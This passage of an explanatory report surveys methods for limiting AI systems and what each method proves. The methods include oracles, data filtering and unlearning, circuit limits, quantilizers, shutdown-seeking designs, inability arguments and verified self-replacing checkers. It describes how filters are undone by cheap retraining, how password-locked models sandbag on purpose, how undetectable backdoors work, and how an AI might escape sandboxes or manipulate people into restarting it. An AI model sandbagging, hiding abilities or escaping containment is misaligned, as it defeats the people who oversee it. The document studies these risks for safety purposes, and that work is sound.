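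Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also says carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such checks are ordinary testing, not proof. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run could have detected an open connection, but a failed attempt would not prove that every other route was closed.

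## Ways to limit what an AI can do, and what is proved about each

A barrier leaves the AI as it is and blocks some of its actions. Developers can also limit the AI itself by restricting how much information it gives out, what it knows, how much it computes, how hard it searches for the best option, or how broad its goals are. Limits on information, knowledge and computation restrict what a system can do, while limits on search and goals restrict what it is inclined to do, so they hold only if the system works as its designers intended.

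### Oracles that give short answers

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If it must pick from a fixed list of 2ᵏ answers, each answer conveys at most k bits, because k binary digits can number the whole list. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, and an answer picked from a list of 1,024 conveys at most ten. A free reply of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 32,000 can convey nearly 15,000 bits.

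This bound limits how well the oracle can steer events, however intelligent it is. Suppose people act on whatever answer they get, and an answer drawn at random from the list would lead to disaster with probability p. Each answer has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being drawn, so even the worst answer leads to disaster with probability at most 2ᵏ × p. If engineers can show that every answer on the list is safe to act on, then p is zero and the oracle cannot cause a disaster through its answers.

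The bound is of little use when one of the possible answers is dangerous. Suppose the tank is at level 98 and the operator asks whether it is safe to bypass the cut-off and run the pump. A "yes" conveys only one bit, but acting on it floods the town. Here p is one half, so the bound on the probability of disaster is 1. The number of bits measures how many alternatives an answer rules out, but the damage depends on what people do with the answer.

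*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that an oracle might also use its answers to manipulate people into acting for it. This danger remains even if the AI is sealed off and people read its work only after switching it off, because the work could be designed to trick them into restarting the AI outside the sealed environment.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an oracle with no incentive to manipulate its readers. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the oracle receives a score for accuracy only when this happens. An oracle whose only goal is a high score gains nothing from an answer's effect on readers, since nobody reads the answers that are scored. This works only for questions that people can later settle without the oracle's help, such as what next month's water demand will be.

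People can undo the limit on information by asking more questions. A thousand yes-or-no answers convey as much as 67 freely chosen words. An oracle that can choose when to reply, to the nearest second within about 17 minutes, adds ten bits to every answer. A system that conveys only a few bits is also much less useful than a chatbot, so its owners will always have a reason to let it convey more.

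### Filtering what a model learns

A language model might be unable to help with a biological weapon if it never read about the relevant biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They had another AI extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Their strong filter removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A weaker filter, used for the last stage of training, passed such documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

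The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than guessing on questions about potentially dangerous biology, asked in a format that gives fewer clues than ordinary multiple choice. To simulate attackers who had the weights, the researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of such retraining. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but were still well below the unfiltered one.

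However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. An extra safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with such passages.

Later experiments have produced very different results on how durable filtering is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford also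 warn that models that learn quickly may pick up a lot from the few examples a filter misses.

Undoing a filter can take far less training text than these factors suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a novel, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. They raised this about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, by interrupting the original training after every 50 steps to push the model towards *worse* predictions of medical text. That is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text in the original training. The gap between these results and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* probably comes partly from the tests, since a model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it learns particular facts.

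Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences, excluding viral ones. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but retraining restored the lost performance for about $80, even in a model with three billion parameters. They also say that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. That is roughly the price of one of the *Deep Ignorance* retraining runs, which recovered only part of the lost ability. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, because the test and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

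Filtering training data may achieve little when useful and dangerous skills overlap. The Chinese company Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models at about three trillion parameters, but kept general programming data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor.

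Kyle O'Brien now thinks *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety", because attackers can retrain a model or supply the missing text. A capable model may also work out the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it was allowed to learn. Filtering establishes which documents a model was not trained on, but not that the model can't acquire the knowledge in them.

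### Certificates that a model has forgotten

Retraining a model from scratch to remove a few documents takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for faster methods that come with a proof. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines what must be proved. Training involves chance, so it can produce many different models. For any set of possible models, the probability that the removal method produces one of them, divided by the probability that training without the data would, must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities differ by about 10 per cent at most, so someone who examines the model can hardly tell whether it ever used the data.

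Removing a training record from a very simple model is easy. If a model predicts the town's demand as the average of five past records (1, 2, 2, 2 and 3), its prediction is 2. Subtracting the 3 from the total of 10 and dividing by four gives 1.75, exactly what training on the other four records would have given.

For other linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, Guo and colleagues estimate how much the weights would differ if the model had been trained without the record. The small error in this estimate could still reveal something about the record, so they hide the error by adding randomness during training. The bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of removals, which is a problem when dangerous knowledge is spread over thousands of documents.

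It is harder to certify that a deep network has forgotten certain documents, because training can end in many different places and no formula predicts where it would have ended without them. Another survey called *SoK*, on making models forget, describes several methods that add noise to deep networks to obtain a certificate. The proofs need assumptions about how training behaves, and *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) leaves open whether the kind of assumption it makes holds for transformers. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to each record, but for noisy training it gives a full certificate only for a simple linear model.

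Even a perfect certificate would not show that a model lacks a capability. Filtering means training from scratch without the data, which satisfies the definition with ε equal to zero. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* therefore had the strongest possible certificate for every document removed, but they could still use facts from those documents when someone supplied them.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

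A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it can do only a limited number of steps in a row. Computer scientists make this precise with a class of problems called TC0. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

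Transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The results assume some limit on numerical precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) allows far more precision than any practical computer uses.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives a list of swaps. Following the ball one swap at a time is easy, but a transformer that answers in one pass has to find the ball's final position without going through the list in order. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC0 circuits can do this for lists of every length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that, under similar assumptions, a transformer cannot determine in one pass whether a route connects two points on an arbitrary map.

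These exclusions rest on conjectures. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still listed proving that some explicit task lies outside TC0 as a central open problem. More is known about circuits that a single simple procedure can generate for all input lengths, as is the case for transformers. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that such circuits cannot compute the permanent, the quantity in Valiant's conjecture. So no transformer can calculate the permanents of tables of every size in a single pass.

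This theorem limits what an AI can do, but it offers little safety. An AI could still give the right answer for every table up to some fixed size, because a large enough circuit can store all the answers. TC0 also includes multiplication, division and sorting, and an AI needs no long calculation to recite a memorised recipe for a poison.

The limit disappears when the model can write down enough intermediate steps. In the cups example, it writes down the ball's position after each swap and reads it back, so it only has to handle one swap at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 20 steps for a million tokens), the model stays inside TC0, at least with one common way of rounding numbers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, if the number of steps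 can grow as a fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. With no cap on the steps, a transformer can carry out any program.

A tool that runs code has the same effect, and today's agents use both written steps and such tools. A developer could keep the limit by removing the tools and capping the written steps, but the model would lose most of its ability to work on long problems.

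### Quantilizers

A system that always picks the highest-scoring option will find any mistake in the scoring. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a less forceful alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the schedules a competent engineer might propose for the tank. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the engineer was to propose each one.

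Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest get probability zero, so

Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of the action, which may be anything as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

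expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

With q = 0.01, the expected cost rises at most a hundredfold. If one in a million of the engineer's schedules would cause a flood, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Nobody has to define the cost or even know what it is, which makes the bound attractive for dangers that people have not thought of.

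The tank planner that searched 10,000 schedules always picked the one that wrongly looked safe and cheap. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that treats all the schedules as equally likely picks at random from the 100 that look best, so it chooses the bad one 1% of the time. That is 100 times as often as a purely random choice would, which is the most its bound of 1/q allows.

The guarantee weakens if the system makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, and the engineer would take each with probability 1 in 1,000. The engineer then causes the disaster with probability 1 in a billion. If the system quantilizes each step separately, the probability of each step may rise to 1 in 10 and the probability of the disaster to 1 in 1,000, a millionfold increase. Quantilizing the whole plan at once limits the increase to a factor of 100, but requires a trusted distribution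 over whole plans.

The trusted distribution is also the weakest part in practice. Developers would probably train a network to imitate the engineer, and if the network proposes disasters more often than the engineer does, the bound rises. They would also be tempted to lower q, because the top 1 per cent of human proposals may not contain anything beyond human ability. A smaller q gives better scores but weakens the guarantee.

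### An agent whose goals end at the door

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described an agent that should have no use for power over the outside world. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, asks it for help and gives it rewards. The agent tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode, which lasts for a fixed number of steps. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the agent could cause outside happens too late to earn it a reward.

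The agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could get this wrong. It might conclude that its reward is whatever the operator types in the room, but its experience might fit equally well with a reward that depends on something that happens outside after the door opens. If it believed the second explanation, it would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues have the agent consider many possible models of the world and give less initial weight to those that need more memory.

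The paper assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and that any accurate model in which later events outside the room affect the reward needs more memory than the true one. The second assumption is plausible because such a model has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. The paper proves that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as designers increase the penalty on memory, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

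"Eventually" is a serious weakness, since the theorem doesn't rule out the agent being dangerous until then. Nobody could run the agent as described, because it compares an enormous number of programs. The proof also covers only what the agent tries to achieve, so an operator who leaves with its advice may still do great damage by following it.

### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes building powerful AI systems for particular jobs instead of unlimited ones. A Bounded AI may have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain and within constraints. For each system, the developers would state how large its effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The system counts as a Bounded AI if these statements are enough to rule out unacceptable damage.

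One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It should be bad at modelling human psychology, so that it cannot manipulate the staff, and bad at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. An independent reviewer checks each experiment for safety before it begins.

No theorem supports the proposal. It relies on a conjecture that some combinations of abilities are strong enough to deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence but too weak to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports the conjecture for one narrow task. Mateusz also points to early language models with uneven abilities, such as one that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. But that unevenness was accidental, and developers have since worked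 hard to remove it.

Some jobs also seem to need the abilities that the proposal forbids. The post's programming agent must write good software but be unable to plant hidden flaws, and anyone who knows how to avoid such flaws also knows how to make them. Moonshot's small reduction in hacking ability suggests that these skills are hard to separate. Mateusz accepts that such domains are common and the most dangerous, and he excludes all AI safety research because people understand it too poorly.

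### An AI that wants to be switched off

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. Conitzer instead explores an AI whose main goal is to be switched off and whose second goal, if it fails at that, is to be useful. This builds on earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (enclosed computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple off switch just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. An AI of ordinary ability cannot reach the switch, so it does useful work instead. An AI that is becoming dangerous can escape the inner sandbox, and it switches itself off.

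This requires that each dangerous ability give the AI an easy way to get itself switched off. For example, the developers could set up a public website and switch the AI off as soon as anything visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or that could talk a person into visiting a page, would use that ability to stop itself at once. For manipulation, the developers could also set puzzles about what people are thinking, which are easier than manipulating anyone, and switch the AI off when it solves one.

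Conitzer describes an AI's abilities as a list of numbers, one for each ability, and gives an informal proof that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes the following about every dangerous list of abilities, c.

- Some list a, lower than c in every ability, is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Before creating an AI as strong as c, developers will test one whose abilities lie between a and c.
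- The AI they test will immediately escape and press the switch.
- The developers will then stop building stronger AI.

Suppose the abilities are persuasion and hacking, and an AI is dangerous at scores of 8 and 6 but can escape at 5 and 4. If developers test an AI with scores of 6 and 5, it switches itself off and they go no further. If their next model jumps from 4 and 3 to 8 and 6, they get no warning. An AI that scores 9 for persuasion and 1 for hacking can switch itself off only if it has an exit that takes almost no hacking.

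Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and wrote them out partly to show how hard it would be to make the scheme foolproof. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, or respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The AI might choose a terrible way to get switched off, such as destroying the world, or first build other AIs to make sure it stays off. Training may also leave it with goals that nobody intended. Today's language models do not simply pursue the goal in their instructions, and one that had learned to complete every task might finish its second goal before turning to the first.

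Another danger is that the scheme might work for years, leaving people completely dependent on the AI, before the AI finds the switch. Conitzer suggests exits that an AI either finds at once or never finds. He presents the scheme as one tool among several, which can be added to other safety methods. That seems fair, because the assumption about what the AI will choose to do is almost as hard to establish as the AI's safety.

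### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too. The testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a better-equipped attacker might get better results from it.

Government agencies tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, and it failed to run code of its choice in any of them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. By the 3/n rule, Kimi K3's true success rate is probably below about 7 per cent, but that could still be high enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts. Since Moonshot has released the weights, attackers can also retrain the model before using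 it.

A model might also fail on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining on a few good examples often brought out the hidden ability without the password, so testers who can retrain a model have a much better chance of finding what it can do. They still have no guarantee, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some networks can contain undetectable backdoors, where no efficient test can find behaviour that only a secret key sets off.

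Developers therefore write *inability arguments*, which are meant to show why a model's failures in tests imply that it could not cause a given harm. They are one kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker and, for each, chooses test tasks that should be easier than the real attack. The developer then argues that the list is complete, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, and that a model that fails the easier tasks would also fail at the real attack.

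This is much better than a test score alone, because critics can attack each step. A wide margin also helps, since a model that cannot write a working program is unlikely to write a new computer virus. But no step is a proof, and the claim that the list is complete is especially hard to support. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to retraining as strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability. It is better evidence than the model failing a test, but it covers only the kinds of retraining that somebody has tried.

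Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. By May 2025 Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. O'Brien gives another example. In the summer of 2025, *Deep Ignorance* played down the danger of models that look up missing knowledge, because an attacker with a search tool could use the tool directly. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had AI agents running experiments around the clock and no longer found that argument convincing.

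## Proving that a successor keeps the constraints

An argument that a model is too weak to do harm does not apply to a stronger successor, and a proof about one controller does not cover its replacement. If AI systems come to design their own successors, they may also have to do much of the work of proving those successors safe.

For the tank, the proof can be easy. If the successor is a fixed rule that stops the pump above 94 instead of 95, the same three cases prove it safe. The proof is much harder if the successor will work out for itself what to do, perhaps with more data and faster computers than its parent has. The parent can't list the successor's decisions in advance, and if it could, there would be little reason to build the successor. Chess programmers face a mild version of this problem. They can't predict their program's moves, but they can prove that it makes only legal ones,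 because they know how it chooses. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the name "Vingean principle", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the requirement that trust in a successor should rest on how it decides and not on a prediction of what it will do.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the designers know about its surroundings, which events count as rewards, and what the starting program is. The searcher tries candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

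*Making this rewrite now gives a higher expected reward, over the rest of the machine's life, than leaving the program as it is.*

The machine then makes the rewrite at once. "Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the machine runs the tank and finds a rewrite that cuts the electricity bill by 2 per cent but would stop it from finding one next week that saves 10 per cent. Waiting is better, so the statement is false and the machine has no proof of it. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

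The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because people "cannot do much either" without a proof. But people routinely adopt new methods without a proof because they see that they work better, which is how neural networks replaced hand-written rules in chess programs.

The proof is also about reward rather than safety. If the designers forgot to give floods a negative reward, the machine could prove that a rewrite is an improvement even though it would flood the town. A safer version would have to prove that the rewritten program never breaks a constraint. This is simpler in one way, because the machine doesn't have to compare the rewrite with every alternative it might find later. But if the new program will also act on its own proofs, the old program has to prove that those proofs are reliable.

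### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, showed why this is a problem. Suppose the parent and the successor both reason in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The successor takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. Before building the successor, the parent tries to prove in T that all the successor's actions will be safe. The obvious argument has three steps.

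1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, and step 3 follows from the other two. Anyone who trusts T will accept step 2 without hesitation. But the parent has to *prove* step 2 in T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. For any statement S,

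if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

So T can prove step 2 for an action only if T can already prove that the action is safe. The parent would need a separate safety proof for every action the successor might take, which it can't provide.

For example, an order of 4 units when the tank is at level 97 could raise the level to 101, so T proves that the order is unsafe. Step 2 requires the parent to prove that if T proves this order safe, then it is safe. Because the order is unsafe, this amounts to proving that T never proves it safe. T would contradict itself if it proved the order both safe and unsafe, so the parent has to prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the parent cannot complete step 2 even for this clearly unsafe order.

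The proof of Löb's theorem starts from the assumption that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Gödel's methods let us write a self-referential sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Putting this together with L itself, T proves S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
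3. With the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then S". But that sentence is L, so T has proved L.
4. By step 1, T proves S.

### Running out of theories

The parent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every statement of the form "if T₀ proves S, then S". A parent that reasons in T₁ has step 2 as an axiom and can approve a successor that reasons in T₀. T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on.

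But each successor then has a weaker theory than its parent. A system that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈. The tenth successor has T₀, and by this method it can't approve another system that acts on proofs in T₀. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows 1,000 successors, but the last one has the same limit.

Very little ordinary mathematics is lost in the weaker theories, and T₀ works as well as T₁₀ for the tank's arithmetic. A system that uses a weaker theory mainly loses the ability to approve successors, which is the ability a self-improving system most needs. The designers can't solve this by adding an axiom to a theory saying that everything the same theory proves is true, because by Löb's theorem the theory would then prove every statement, including that it is safe to order 4 units at level 97.

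### Counting the updates

Parametric polymorphism is one way around the descent. It ties the strength of the theory to a number that the proofs leave unspecified. Each parent relies on one more level of trust than its successor, but it also has one more update ahead of it. If a single proof works for every value of that number, every generation can use the same requirement.

Fallenstein and Kumar built a version of this in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), and describe it in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015). They start with a copy of HOL described inside HOL. Everything the inner copy proves is true in a certain mathematical model, and for each statement S the user supplies, their software proves that S means the same inside the model and outside. The outer logic can therefore prove "if the inner logic proves S, then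 S".

The model's construction assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. If the standard axioms are consistent, they can't prove that such a size exists. A proof in the inner copy can't use the same assumption, so the ladder of theories appears here too. If the inner proof assumes n of these cardinals, one inside another, the outer logic has to assume n + 1.

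Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself. It installs an update only with a proof that, for every number t, the update and its later updates stay safe for t replacements, assuming t levels of large cardinals. The original system is then safe for t + 1 replacements, assuming t + 1 levels, with the extra level accounting for the extra replacement. Each update can require the same kind of proof for the next one, even when it changes the replacement mechanism.

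The proof still assumes that enough levels exist for every t. This holds if there is a still larger infinity, called a Mahlo cardinal, and set theorists often assume there is. The safety of the file then depends on the existence of very large infinite sets, but in practice the assumption amounts to confidence in the logic. Nobody has found a contradiction in it, though ordinary methods can't rule one out.

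Counting replacements works better for constraints than for tasks. A system that breaks a constraint does so after some definite number of replacements, so a proof for every t rules that out. But suppose some version of the tank's controller must eventually test the flood alarm, and each version leaves the test to the next. The alarm never gets tested, yet after any number of replacements a later version could still test it, so there is no point at which the requirement has been broken. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

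The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof. It proves the trust principle but does not include a working operating system that replaces itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work met difficulties that were not apparent from the theory, and gives simple model agents inside HOL as the next goal.

### Probability in place of proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can have nearly complete knowledge of its own probabilities. If the system assigns a statement a probability strictly between two limits, it is certain that the probability lies between them.

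"Nearly" matters because of sentences such as G, defined as "the probability of G is below one half". If the system gave G a probability of 0.4, it would assign probability 1 to the claim that G's probability is below one half. That claim is G itself, so this contradicts the 0.4. If the system gave G a probability of 0.6, it would assign probability 1 to G being false, which is also a contradiction. The probability of G must therefore be exactly one half. The system can pin down this probability to any number of decimal places, but it can never establish which side of one half the probability falls on. This small imprecision avoids the contradiction. However, no computer can calculate these probabilities.

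Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method that a computer can in principle run to give probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The probabilities improve with more computation. They act like prices in a betting market, set so that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One of the method's many consequences is a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if the system learned that it would later give a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it would give the statement about 90 per cent now.

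These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. According to Demski and colleagues, the early probabilities can be almost anything. A safety engineer who has to approve an update soon can't wait that long, and would get a probability rather than the proof that the other methods give.

### Recent work on agents that do not want to change

Demski and colleagues ask whether a system would want to change how it decides, instead of whether it can prove its successor safe. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles on a floor. Their agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, judged by what they would have wanted to commit to before seeing the situation.

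The easy theorem covers an agent that chooses its entire plan at once and whose results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For every plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic system settles every future decision in one calculation.

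An agent that decides one case at a time can make choices that together earn less than it could have earned. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing if the choices differ. If it expects its other choice to be red each time, it chooses red twice and receives $5. It would have received $10 if it had rewritten itself to choose green.

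The main theorem of Demski and colleagues excludes such cases by assumption. The agent knows that it will follow its present decision rule later, but not what it will do. Each rewrite must change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must not underestimate the value of its later choice. Under these assumptions, rewriting itself to force a later choice is never better than leaving that choice to its later self. Demski and colleagues compare the condition about value to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle.

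Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last requirement. If the agent's estimates can be wrong by a small amount, it may prefer a rewrite, but by no more than that amount. This preference disappears as the agent learns only if the error shrinks to zero across all possible rewrites together, which the note does not guarantee.

These results are mathematical sketches that Demski and colleagues say are far from giving practical advice. They also protect whatever the agent already values, so an agent that cares only about cheap electricity would keep that goal as reliably as another would keep the goal of a dry town.

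### One checker that never changes

Engineers can avoid most of this by not letting the system change the part that approves changes. Fallenstein and Kumar describe this simpler design before presenting their own. Each update must come with a proof that it will be safe until it is replaced. A simple comparison of the code then confirms that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or removes it.

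In the tank example, the proof would have to show that the new controller keeps the level between 7 and 100 from *any* starting level in that range. A controller that is safe if it starts between 20 and 80, but not if it starts at 97, must be rejected, because the level could be 97 when it takes over from its predecessor.

If the first controller is safe and each later one passes this check, all of them are safe, however many there are. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because no controller has to prove that the checker is correct. People accept its correctness once, from outside the system. The proofs are about water levels, not about what T can prove. Every generation uses the same theory T for its proofs, so the theory never gets weaker.

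The obstacle returns if a controller searches for proofs in T and acts on any order it proves safe. To approve this controller, the checker would need a proof that T's proofs can be trusted. The designers can avoid this by making the controller send each order and its proof through the fixed checker before the order reaches the pump. The checker then acts as a containment layer, but it has to check a proof for every order.

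People still have to trust the axioms, the checker's code, the hardware and the specification. They also have to ensure that no one can install software without going through the checker, and keep the world model up to date. If the town fits a pump that delivers 8 units, the checker will keep accepting controllers that stop the pump above 95 until someone updates the model, because their proofs are still valid for the old pump. The theorems on self-rewriting programs also imply that any sound checker will reject some safe successors.

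The arrangement also fixes T, so a system that discovered a better logic could not adopt it without human approval. This seems more of an advantage than a drawback for safety, at least until people have much more experience with self-improving systems.

### Two programs that verify their own next versions

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis completed in 2009, starts with a small proof checker that accepts only very simple steps. It replaces this checker many times, moving up through a series of levels to one that handles the complicated steps people use. Kookamara, Davis's website, describes a chain in which checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on, so anyone who trusts A can trust the rest.

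Before B takes over, A has to check a proof that B accepts only formulas that A could also accept, given a long enough proof. T can prove such a statement because the statement only compares two programs and does not assert that A's theorems are true. B can be faster than A in the way that multiplication is faster than repeated addition. Multiplication gets 300 × 7 = 2,100 in one step instead of 299 additions, but it never reaches a total that repeated addition couldn't.

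Milawa's successors therefore become faster and more convenient, but they can't prove anything that the original couldn't prove in principle. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their trust principle could allow a new checker to prove more than the old one, as long as everything it proved was true. That would require the extra assumptions about large cardinals.

When each program verifies its successor, every guarantee depends on the first program being sound. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, therefore verified the starting program using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of the core program follow the logic, and that Jitawa, the software that runs the program, does so correctly. Jitawa has 8,200 lines of verified machine code. The final theorem is that Milawa never proves a false statement,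 no matter how it has extended itself.

Even here, people have to trust HOL4, the processor and an unverified 200-line program that starts Jitawa. Milawa's user interface lets users skip proofs or add any axiom, but this does no harm because the verified core checks the finished proof.

CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, and a compiler can corrupt the successors it builds. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an altered compiler that puts a backdoor into the login program and copies the alteration into every new compiler it builds. The new compiler's source code can be completely clean. A proof about that source code would not help, because the alteration is in the machine code that the old compiler produced.

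The CakeML team had their compiler compile itself inside the HOL proof assistant. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function, proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires, and then applied the function to its own source. The theorem therefore covers the machine code of the compiler that people download. The latest version translates programs through eight intermediate languages and produces code for six kinds of processor. If developers improve the compiler, they have to prove the new version correct in HOL, which serves as the fixed checker.

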